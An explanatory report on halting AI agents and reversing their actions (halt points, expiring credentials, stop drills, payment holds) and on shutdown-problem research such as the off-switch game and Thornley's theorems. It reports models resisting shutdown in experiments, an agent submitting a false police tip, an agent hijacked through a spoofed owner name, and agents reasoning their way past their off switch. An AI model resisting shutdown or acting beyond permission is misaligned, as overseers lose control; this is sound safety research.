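Better records of real incidents would also help. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Minor incidents matter just as much for estimating R, because the estimate will be far too high if companies report only the failures that reached hundreds of agents and leave out those that stopped after one or two.

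## Stopping a running AI agent and reversing its actions

An AI agent runs in several places at once, so stopping it in one place can leave the rest running. Even a complete stop doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already sent. A company that uses agents therefore has to plan where to halt them and which actions it will be able to reverse.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where somebody can halt an agent. Different organisations usually control them, and halting the agent at any one of them does not fully stop it.

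| Place | What a halt there achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model produces no new requests | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| Access to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The harness may retry or use another tool | The company using the agent |
| The server running the harness | The harness stops | Someone can start it again elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
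| The servers running the model | The model stops answering | The harness, with requests already sent | The model's provider |
| The chips | The model can't run on them | Copies on other chips | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Copies elsewhere, and effects on other systems | The utility or data centre |

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent rents its model from a provider and runs the harness on a cloud company's server. The firm can cut off the agent's access to the bank account and shut down the harness, but only the provider can stop the model. The firm's controls are enough for this agent, because money leaves only through the bank connection. The firm should cancel the agent's access at the bank, because a running harness may still have the password in memory after the firm deletes it from its own settings.

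An agent with many tools is harder to stop by withdrawing its access. If it loses its email account, it may send the same message through a chat program, so the firm has to block every route or shut down the harness. Cloud services can also restart a program automatically when it stops unexpectedly, which is useful after a crash but can restart an agent that the firm stopped on purpose.

Shutting off the chips or the power supply looks more final, but few people can order it. Perez notes that export controls govern who can acquire advanced chips, not what their owners run on them. Chip makers are starting to offer something closer to a stop. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September, a product that aims to monitor agents and quarantine any that leave their boundaries.

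Cutting the power works on the equipment in one building. But powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and plan for services to stay up even if someone pulls the power on some of the machines. Backup systems that keep a bank's website online would keep an agent online too. A power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

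The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through shared storage, which is another place to intervene. Closing such a channel makes it harder for agents to work together, though it doesn't halt any single agent.

When stopping an agent requires several organisations, someone has to get them to cooperate. Perez recalls Conficker, a self-spreading program that appeared in November 2008. Antivirus companies, service providers and the registries that manage internet addresses worked together to contain it, but the group was voluntary. One participant said afterwards that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because they would have quit.

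### Why sent payments survive every stop

Shutting down the harness prevents a payment that is still only a proposal inside it. Once the harness has sent the instruction, the bank has its own copy and will carry it out even if the agent no longer exists, so the firm has to ask the bank to cancel the payment. After the money has reached another account, the firm depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank to return the money.

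Email works similarly, because the recipient's server stores its own copy of a message, which remains after the sender's copy is deleted. Perez's six places include neither the recipient's computer nor the supplier's bank account, so no combination of stops can undo a message or payment that has already been sent.

An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. After halting the invoice agent, the firm should get a list of pending payments from the bank, cancel the doubtful ones and check completed payments against its own records before restarting the agent. Otherwise, the agent may make new mistakes before anyone has finished sorting out the earlier ones.

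### Hosted models and published weights

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on 9 June. Mythos was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, separate programs diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, but someone demonstrated a way around these safeguards before the government issued its order. According to a news report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

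Anthropic could act this quickly because it hosted the models: customers sent requests to its servers and never had the weights. The stop was also reversible. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. Anthropic had disputed the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. If it was right, customers lost up to nineteen days of access for little gain in safety.

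Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model in this way, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy, alter and run them on their own computers. Taking down the download page affects only people who don't yet have a copy. The remaining options are to block the agents at the services they try to use, or to find the computers and disable their chips or cut their power.

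A hospital that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can stop that copy without asking anyone, and it won't lose the service if a government orders a company abroad to cut it off. Publishing weights makes each copy easier for its owner to stop, but it also means that no one can stop all the copies.

### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

A dead man's switch on a train applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. Expiring permission works similarly in software, ending an agent's access unless it is renewed. An ordinary stop command has to reach the agent's systems and take effect, but expiring permission still works when the connection breaks, as the Westinghouse brake does.

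The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. It calls for credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to have the shortest viable lifetime, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that short-lived credentials are a way to ensure that "agents don't operate in perpetuity".

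Suppose the invoice agent's access to the bank lasts 15 minutes and a separate program renews it every 10 minutes. If the renewals stop, each copy of the agent loses access 5 to 15 minutes later. At the usual error rate, the agent sends on average at most one more undetected wrong payment before it loses access.

The cost comes when renewal fails by accident. If access lasts $L$ minutes and the program renews it every $I$ minutes, the agent is sure to get through a renewal outage only if the outage is shorter than

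$$L - I$$

which here is 5 minutes. In a two-hour outage, the copies would stand idle for about 1 hour and 50 minutes, and roughly 1,800 valid payments would wait. That costs the firm only about 300 dollars even if they all go out a day late. To ride out outages of an hour, the firm would need access that lasts more than an hour, and a faulty agent could then send at least four more wrong payments after the renewals stopped. For paying invoices, the short lifetime is clearly better. A hospital that relies on an agent to sort urgent scans would want a longer one, or a fallback that doesn't need the agent.

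A dead man's switch doesn't work if the driver puts a weight on the pedal. Similarly, if a program renews an agent's access every 10 minutes regardless of what is happening, the access expires only if that program fails. Renewal should depend on evidence, for example that the latest payments match the bank's records and that the monitoring program is running. The agent must also be unable to renew its own access. The NCSC's advice includes having a proxy, a program between the agent and the network, add the credentials to each request so that the agent never has them.

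An agent can also stay connected after its password expires, because some services check the password only at login and then keep the session open. The NCSC counts these open sessions among the credentials that determine how much damage an agent could do.

Researchers have proposed the same idea for the chips that run AI models. In one design that Perez describes, a security module in the chip disables it unless someone periodically renews its licence key. In another, the chip's built-in software needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Such licences could restrict the use of even published weights, as long as they run on licensed chips.

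If chip licences last a month and expire on different days, a chip runs for another two weeks on average after a regulator decides to refuse renewal. Refusing renewal could eventually disable a data centre whose owner ignores the law, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is sending payments now. Much shorter licences would make the licensing service a common cause of failure, because an outage or attack there could disable hospitals' and power companies' systems at the same time. Perez adds that the value of any such scheme depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

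### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

An agent that obeys anyone who sounds plausible is also easy to hijack, not just to stop. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

Perez concludes that authentication has to work independently of the agent. The sender could sign each command with a secret key, and a conventional program could check the signature before cutting the agent's access. The command should also carry a time and name the agent it applies to, so that nobody can record an old one and send it again. The agent then has no opportunity to judge whether the command is genuine, or to refuse it. (Whether an agent can learn to accept a stop willingly is a separate problem.)

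Strict checks can delay a genuine emergency stop, however. An escalator's red button needs no password because the person nearest to the accident must be able to use it. How strict the checks should be depends on how much harm a false stop would do. Pausing the invoice agent for an hour costs the firm less than 160 dollars, so every clerk should be able to do it. Restarting the agent, deleting its records and changing its permissions are more dangerous, so two named managers should have to approve them. Someone could attack a hospital by stopping its system, so that system's stop button needs stricter protection.

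Before an agent starts work, the organisation should settle who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to earlier NCSC guidance described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Who decides can be unclear, for example, when a software supplier builds an agent into a product, because both the supplier and the customer's head of technology might expect to make the decision.

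People outside the organisation may notice the harm first, so they need to know whom to call. OpenAI did not trace the July attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had blocked it. The NCSC now encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up.

### Stop drills

The NCSC advises that an organisation "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" on its agents immediately. Turner explains that, besides ending the agent's own program, the organisation may have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the model. That is easier if these parts run separately, which the NCSC also recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this provisional advice.

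An organisation has to try stopping an AI agent to know whether it can. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls such a test a "stand-down drill". Staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped acting. The article argues that agents should have no access until they pass, and that the drill must include agents working as a team.

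A useful drill for the invoice agent would run while all 20 copies are processing dummy invoices that pay into an account the firm owns. After the stop, staff would try the old credentials at the bank, look for scheduled tasks and wait to see whether anything restarts the harness. They would also time each step. Twelve successful monthly drills are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. A year of successful weekly drills would lower that limit to about 6%, if the drills resemble a real emergency.

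Drills also test the staff, who might fail to use a working stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach to a runway and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a rider by his clothing. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but reminders take little effort.

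Organisations that test AI models have also had to improve how they stop agents. After incidents in the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute committed to monitoring its agents in real time during every test and introducing ways to stop them, according to Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC.

### Noticing takes longer than stopping

Suppose the suppliers' invoices change and the firm's agent starts sending 4 undetected wrong payments an hour. A supplier complains after 6 hours, managers take another hour to decide to stop the agent, and a technician needs half an hour to cut off its access. In those 7.5 hours the agent sends 30 wrong payments, worth 15,000 dollars in total.

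A perfect switch would prevent only the 2 payments made in the last half-hour, while a faster decision could prevent up to 4 more. OpenAI limits the time for this decision for its most severe monitoring alerts. According to Gulf News, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The default is therefore to pause, even when staff are confused or absent. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe problems. That would remove most of the delay in deciding, but every false alarm would also stop the agents.

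The other 24 wrong payments go out before anybody notices the problem, and noticing can take much longer than 6 hours. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A kill switch would not have helped until someone knew what the model had done.

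People are more likely to be slow to detect problems when an agent runs at night or at weekends. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them once the controls have proved effective.

### Holding payments before release

Since an organisation can't count on noticing a problem quickly, it can delay when an action becomes irreversible. Perez proposes that the law require this for specified actions: a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time, and a message would go out only after a delay. Perez would limit the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

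If an agent makes $r$ wrong payments an hour, the firm needs $T$ hours to stop it and a separate system holds each payment for $H$ hours, the number that escape is

$$r \times \max(0,\; T - H)$$

With a 24-hour hold, none of the 30 wrong payments has left when the firm acts after 7.5 hours, so it can still recall all of them. The hold is much less useful when detection is slow:

| Time until the stop | Wrong payments made | Gone with a 24-hour hold | Money gone |
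|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours | 30 | 0 | $0 |
| 63 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | 252 | 156 | $78,000 |
| 60 days | 5,760 | 5,664 | $2.8 million |

These figures assume that the stop also freezes held payments. If it halts only the agent, those payments will go out on schedule. The agent must also be unable to shorten the hold or mark a payment as urgent.

To recall the wrong payments, the firm must first find them. In 7.5 hours the agent sends 7,305 payments to the hold, and about one in 240 is wrong. At three minutes each, checking them all takes 365 hours. To finish before the last payment leaves the hold, 24 hours after the stop, 16 clerks would have to work around the clock. The firm would do better to extend the hold, because an extra day costs about 1,200 dollars in late-payment charges, much less than the 15,000 dollars at risk. If the wrong payments have something in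 common, such as the same new account number, a simple search could find them in seconds.

The hold also costs the firm about 3,900 dollars a day in late charges if it makes every payment a day late. The agent sends 96 undetected wrong payments a day, worth 48,000 dollars in total, so the hold saves money only if staff review the held payments and catch at least 8 of the wrong ones before they go out. Many invoices aren't due for weeks, and the firm can avoid late charges on those by giving them to the agent a day earlier.

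### Undoing an agent's changes

Changes to a company's own records are easier to reverse than payments, because no outsider has to agree. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, has published advice that firms should design their processes so that they can stop an agent and reverse its actions, and should keep backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't access. Perez recommends testing that the firm can restore those backups.

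Restoring a full backup undoes an agent's mistakes, but it also erases the work everyone else has done since the backup was made. If the invoice agent starts corrupting the supplier list on Monday and the firm restores Sunday's copy on Thursday, the clerks lose several days of corrections. With a log of the old value, the new value and the author of every change, a program can reverse only the agent's changes.

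Reversing an agent's actions has to start with the latest one. Suppose the agent changed an account number from A to B and later from B to C. Undoing the later change restores B, and undoing the earlier one then restores A. Undoing them in the opposite order leaves the record at B, which is wrong. If a clerk has edited the entry in the meantime, a person may have to decide which value to keep.

The log should also show what the agent read, because other copies of the agent may have used the wrong account number in their own records. In the earlier example, one wrong record became about 32, so reversing only the original would leave about 31 mistakes in place. An agent that can edit the log could hide its changes, by accident or on purpose, so the NCSC recommends making logs impossible to alter where practical. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a cryptographic record of an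 agent's actions for a similar reason. It also proposes testing an agent's safeguards before use to measure how quickly they detect a problem, whether they contain it and how much harm remains.

Agents already in use often have no rollback, transactional safeguards or isolation from other systems, according to a 2025 survey of agent security cited by Perez. A separate review of 30 agents found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, so a buyer may not be able to find out whether an agent's undo function works before needing it.

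Some actions can't be undone. If an agent emails the staff's salaries to a customer, the company can ask the customer to delete the message, but it can't make the customer forget the figures. A delay before the agent acts is more useful in such cases than for changes to an internal database, where the company can use a good log to repair the damage later.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

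Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to study how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, of which Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then coded the other 1,400, without access to each other's answers, for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

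In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Stops in the other 241 came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

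The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That sounds high, but the usual answer was "nothing", so they would often have agreed by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. The models agreed in 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, with a kappa of only 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements with rules fixed in advance and personally decided the hardest cases. Perez also checked 24 difficult or important incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed their answer in 5. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right, as research on their correlated errors would suggest.

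The 80% figure is not the chance that a harmful agent will go unstopped, because the database collects things that went wrong and may miss agents that somebody quietly stopped before they did damage. The coding rules also do not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In a fatal crash in 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer, and the harm was complete almost at once. Half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before most companies used AI agents.

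Perez judged that a stop was possible in 632 of the 972 incidents without one, but that something needed for it was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in 126. The legal share is high partly because Perez counted harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. But technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm, and in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision.

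Somebody nevertheless stopped the system in 32% of incidents with agentic systems, compared with 18% of incidents with other systems. Perez treats this result with caution because the models were less reliable at classifying autonomy than at identifying what stopped a system. Most of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical stop were physical machines, including 15 vehicles and 8 robots. Only 6 were software agents, too few to show whether a company with an agent like the one that pays invoices is more likely to lack a working switch or a person with the authority to use it.

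## Designing AI agents that accept or seek shutdown

Unlike a simple machine, an AI agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to many other goals. In experiments, some leading models have resisted shutdown, although clearer instructions greatly reduced this resistance.

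*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the designers' task as building an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job competently. Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone. Words such as "want" and "prefer" describe only how the agent acts.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether agents are likely to resist shutdown, since an agent may have many goals at once, including respecting people's wishes, and avoiding shutdown could set back some of them. Russell therefore identifies a reason for an agent to resist but doesn't show that it outweighs the agent's reasons to comply. Whether it does depends on what training produces, so researchers have looked for designs that remove the reason to resist or give the agent a reason to shut down instead.

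### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Interrupting it can teach it unwanted behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. In a simplified version, the robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. It therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip, less than for sorting, and learns to stay indoors. If it could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

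Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an override, in which a separate set of instructions temporarily chooses the robot's actions. Whether the robot learns to avoid overrides then depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move this estimate towards a target:

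$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the robot takes there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Q-learning rates a situation by the best action available in it, whatever the robot does next. Even if an override sends the robot back indoors, Q-learning still rates being outside by the value of carrying a box. Sarsa rates a situation by the action the robot takes next, so each forced return lowers its estimate of the value of being outside. A small change corrects this by having Sarsa replace the forced action, after an override, with one the robot would have chosen for itself.

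The proof assumes a finite number of situations and that the robot can always get from any one to any other, so no mistake is permanent. It also requires that the overrides not be certain from the start, because a robot that people always bring back would never learn what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, which suggests that great ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruption. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models with reinforcement learning.

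A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This removes its reason to disable the switch, but also any reason to prepare for a stop. If the company halted the invoice agent at 2 a.m. every night, it would want the agent to finish its current batch first. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

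An agent might also accept being shut down because the person at the switch knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would do so. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while being off is worth 0. Acting at once gives, on average,

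$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

A person who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring gives $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The robot does better by leaving its switch in working order. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring gives

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e$$

This is less than 4 if the person errs more than one time in three, and the robot then does better by acting without permission. The limit becomes much stricter as the robot becomes more confident:

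| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an errorless person | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

About 99% of the invoice agent's proposals are right. With these payoffs, an agent that is 99% confident in a proposal would have no reason to defer to a clerk who errs on more than 2% of payments. A tired clerk could easily make that many mistakes. Like abstention, the design is weakest when the agent is confident but wrong.

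In the table, people err equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring to them more attractive for serious decisions. They also accept that deferring isn't always right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Making the robot less certain about what the person wants gives it more reason to defer, but also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. This reasoning also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it could find out in another way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

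*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations of a similar game in which the person sometimes made mistakes. A robot that used a single best estimate of the person's preferences, as standard neural networks do, never deferred to the person, while robots that tracked their uncertainty about those preferences sometimes did.

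### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers agents in general, whether or not they aim to benefit anyone. Suppose an agent expects a 30% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. It can lower the chance to 10% by interfering or raise it to 90% by trying to get the button pressed. If running is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0, interfering has an expected value of 9, leaving the button alone 7, and trying to get it pressed 1. If being off is worth more than running, the order reverses, so leaving the button alone is never the single best choice.

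Thornley's first theorem extends this to agents that don't assign numbers to outcomes. It has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect.
- Moving probability between prospects it rates equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
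- It doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get it pressed. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third implies that agents patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. An agent planning a year's work might therefore use resources today to protect itself from a shutdown next month.

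Thorstad objects that an agent's preferences may change when someone asks it to stop. A dog with something disgusting in its mouth would rather eat it, but may still drop it on command. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could treat the request as a sign of danger, as in the off-switch game, and might also prefer not to disobey. That would break the sixth condition. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train agents to be averse to interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that such specific training is needed only if the agent otherwise ignores urgent human warnings, which the theorems don't establish. This reply is good for catastrophes, where a warning gives the agent a lot of information, but weaker for routine stops, because an agent may reasonably think a clerk paused it by mistake.

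### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes an agent with a preferential gap between running and being off. The agent doesn't rank the two options, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't create a preference. By contrast, an agent that rated them exactly equally would have a reason to interfere with shutdown if running became slightly more valuable. The full condition is that the agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. For example, it would rather make 100 correct payments in an hour than 90, but has no preference between working for one hour and working for two.

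Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave in this way in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves from square to square. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. Cullen and colleagues rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently whatever the length of the run, and for varying that length. They measured the second property with

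$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

where $\Pr(l)$ is the chance that a run lasts $l$ steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and efficiency.

The neutral agents still delay their shutdown about half the time when two lengths are possible. But they have little reason to give up coins for a delay, because that would lower their efficiency at any given length. The design therefore suits systems in which interfering with a stop would lower the agent's efficiency.

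Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 10, while a neutral one averages 5.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency measure leaves out this loss. The loss would matter little for the invoice agent if the company set its working hours, but more for an agent that has to decide how long a research project should take.

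### Why a large bonus for obedience isn't enough

On an ordinary scale of value, developers can't make the reward for obeying a stop large enough to outweigh everything else an agent could gain. Benavoli and colleagues show that enough small gains on such a scale always add up to more than any fixed amount.

Suppose each payment is worth 1 point to the invoice agent and obeying a stop is worth 1,000. At the usual 1,000 payments an hour, ignoring the stop scores higher if doing so keeps the copies running for more than an hour. A bonus of a million points only raises that limit to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An infinite bonus removes the limit but makes the agent useless, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 1, so good and bad work score the same once the agent has obeyed.

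Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to keep two separate scores, for obedience and for the task, and to compare them as a dictionary orders words. The agent looks at the task score only if the obedience scores are equal:

$$(1,\,3) \text{ beats } (0,\,1{,}000{,}000), \qquad (1,\,5) \text{ beats } (1,\,3)$$

Under this design, no amount of work can outweigh a stop command, and the agent can still tell good work from bad. The obedience score has to depend on the command, because otherwise the agent would always seek shutdown or always avoid it. The agent earns the point by staying on if nobody has asked it to stop and by shutting down if somebody has.

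Giving obedience absolute priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If the agent compares average obedience scores, it will prefer any action that raises the probability of obedience by one in a billion over any amount of useful work, so it might spend all its time testing its off switch. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with the rule "do not kill", which would forbid driving if a robot took it literally. They consider a stop command easier to handle because its meaning is clear, provided that something can take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot switches off.

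*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks safety above the task. Its ranked goals include preserving people's access to the off switch and telling the truth, so that the agent has no reason to trick anyone into pressing it. The paper also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent may stop whenever someone tells it to and still do more harm than good before it stops.

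### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes reversing the incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown the agent's main goal. A 2016 design shows the difficulty with this approach. Its agent received a negative reward at every step until it shut down, so it would stop as soon as it could, which was fairly safe but not useful (*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, 2024).

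Conitzer proposes making the shutdown button hard to reach. The AI runs inside two nested enclosures. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the button lies between them. If the AI can break out of the inner enclosure, it presses the button; otherwise, it does best by pursuing its second goal of helping people through a restricted connection. For example, if free internet access would be dangerous, the developers could set up a public web page that switches the AI off when it visits.

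Just as excess pressure opens a relief valve, the ability that makes the AI dangerous in Conitzer's design lets it reach the button, so nobody has to notice the danger first. But unlike a boiler, which has a single pressure to relieve, an AI can have many dangerous abilities, and the developers need an exit for each. For example, an AI might become good at manipulating people while remaining unable to solve the puzzles that open the inner enclosure.

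Unlike a valve, an AI that seeks shutdown may also find harmful ways to reach its goal. Conitzer mentions an AI that destroys the world to make sure it is off, or creates other AIs to check that it stays off. A more ordinary danger is that it misbehaves so that people will stop it. If the invoice agent had this goal and couldn't reach its button, it could send twenty payments to the same new account and wait for the company to shut it down. The more reliably the company stopped misbehaving agents, the better this would work. Conitzer suggests promising the AI a shutdown in return for good work, but misbehaviour might still be quicker. The company could restrict a misbehaving agent without switching it off, but would then give up its simplest emergency measure.

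Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the design to prevent a dangerous AI from ever being created:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to leave the inner enclosure.
- Developers test an AI strong enough to leave, but not yet dangerous, before they try anything stronger.
- That AI leaves at once and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

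The last assumption may be the least realistic. A company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure and restart the product. Conitzer also worries about an AI that works well for years and then finds a way out after people have come to depend on it. The exits should therefore be puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

### Gloor's "fail-safe" AI

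Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, uses "fail-safe" in a different sense, to mean identifying the worst futures and steering away from them. The amount of suffering could vary enormously even among futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity, and avoiding the worst ones may be much easier than getting everything right. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes the aim as limiting the damage if developers fail to give advanced AI human values.

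Such an AI would not be fail-safe, since it never reaches a safe state. It is closer to a car's crumple zone, which makes a crash less harmful but doesn't prevent it. The proposal could still be valuable if the other designs fail. But it sets an aim without specifying a mechanism, so engineers would first have to decide which behaviour to train. They also couldn't observe the failure it is meant for until it was too late.

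### Training, checking and copying

Developers can't simply write a goal into a language model. Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one influence on what a model does. If earlier training taught the model to complete every task, it may delay shutdown until it has finished its second goal, regardless of the priorities set in the prompt.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports some encouraging results for a method that rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent accepts being stopped or changed. In a gridworld, agents trained on the rewritten goal usually accepted shutdown. Agents given extra reward for accepting, or forced by their programming to accept through the official channel, almost never behaved as intended. In a second test, involving a change of goal, a large extra reward worked about as well as the new method. Language models that had to write code to pass a series of tests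 also resisted much less when their instructions contained the rewritten goal. This experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show that training can make the behaviour last.

Good behaviour in training also has to carry over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In some new situations, most of those goals are better served by staying on, so the agent would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because models learn general concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. The criticism is fair, but models also generalise in ways their developers don't expect, so training should include many different stop requests.

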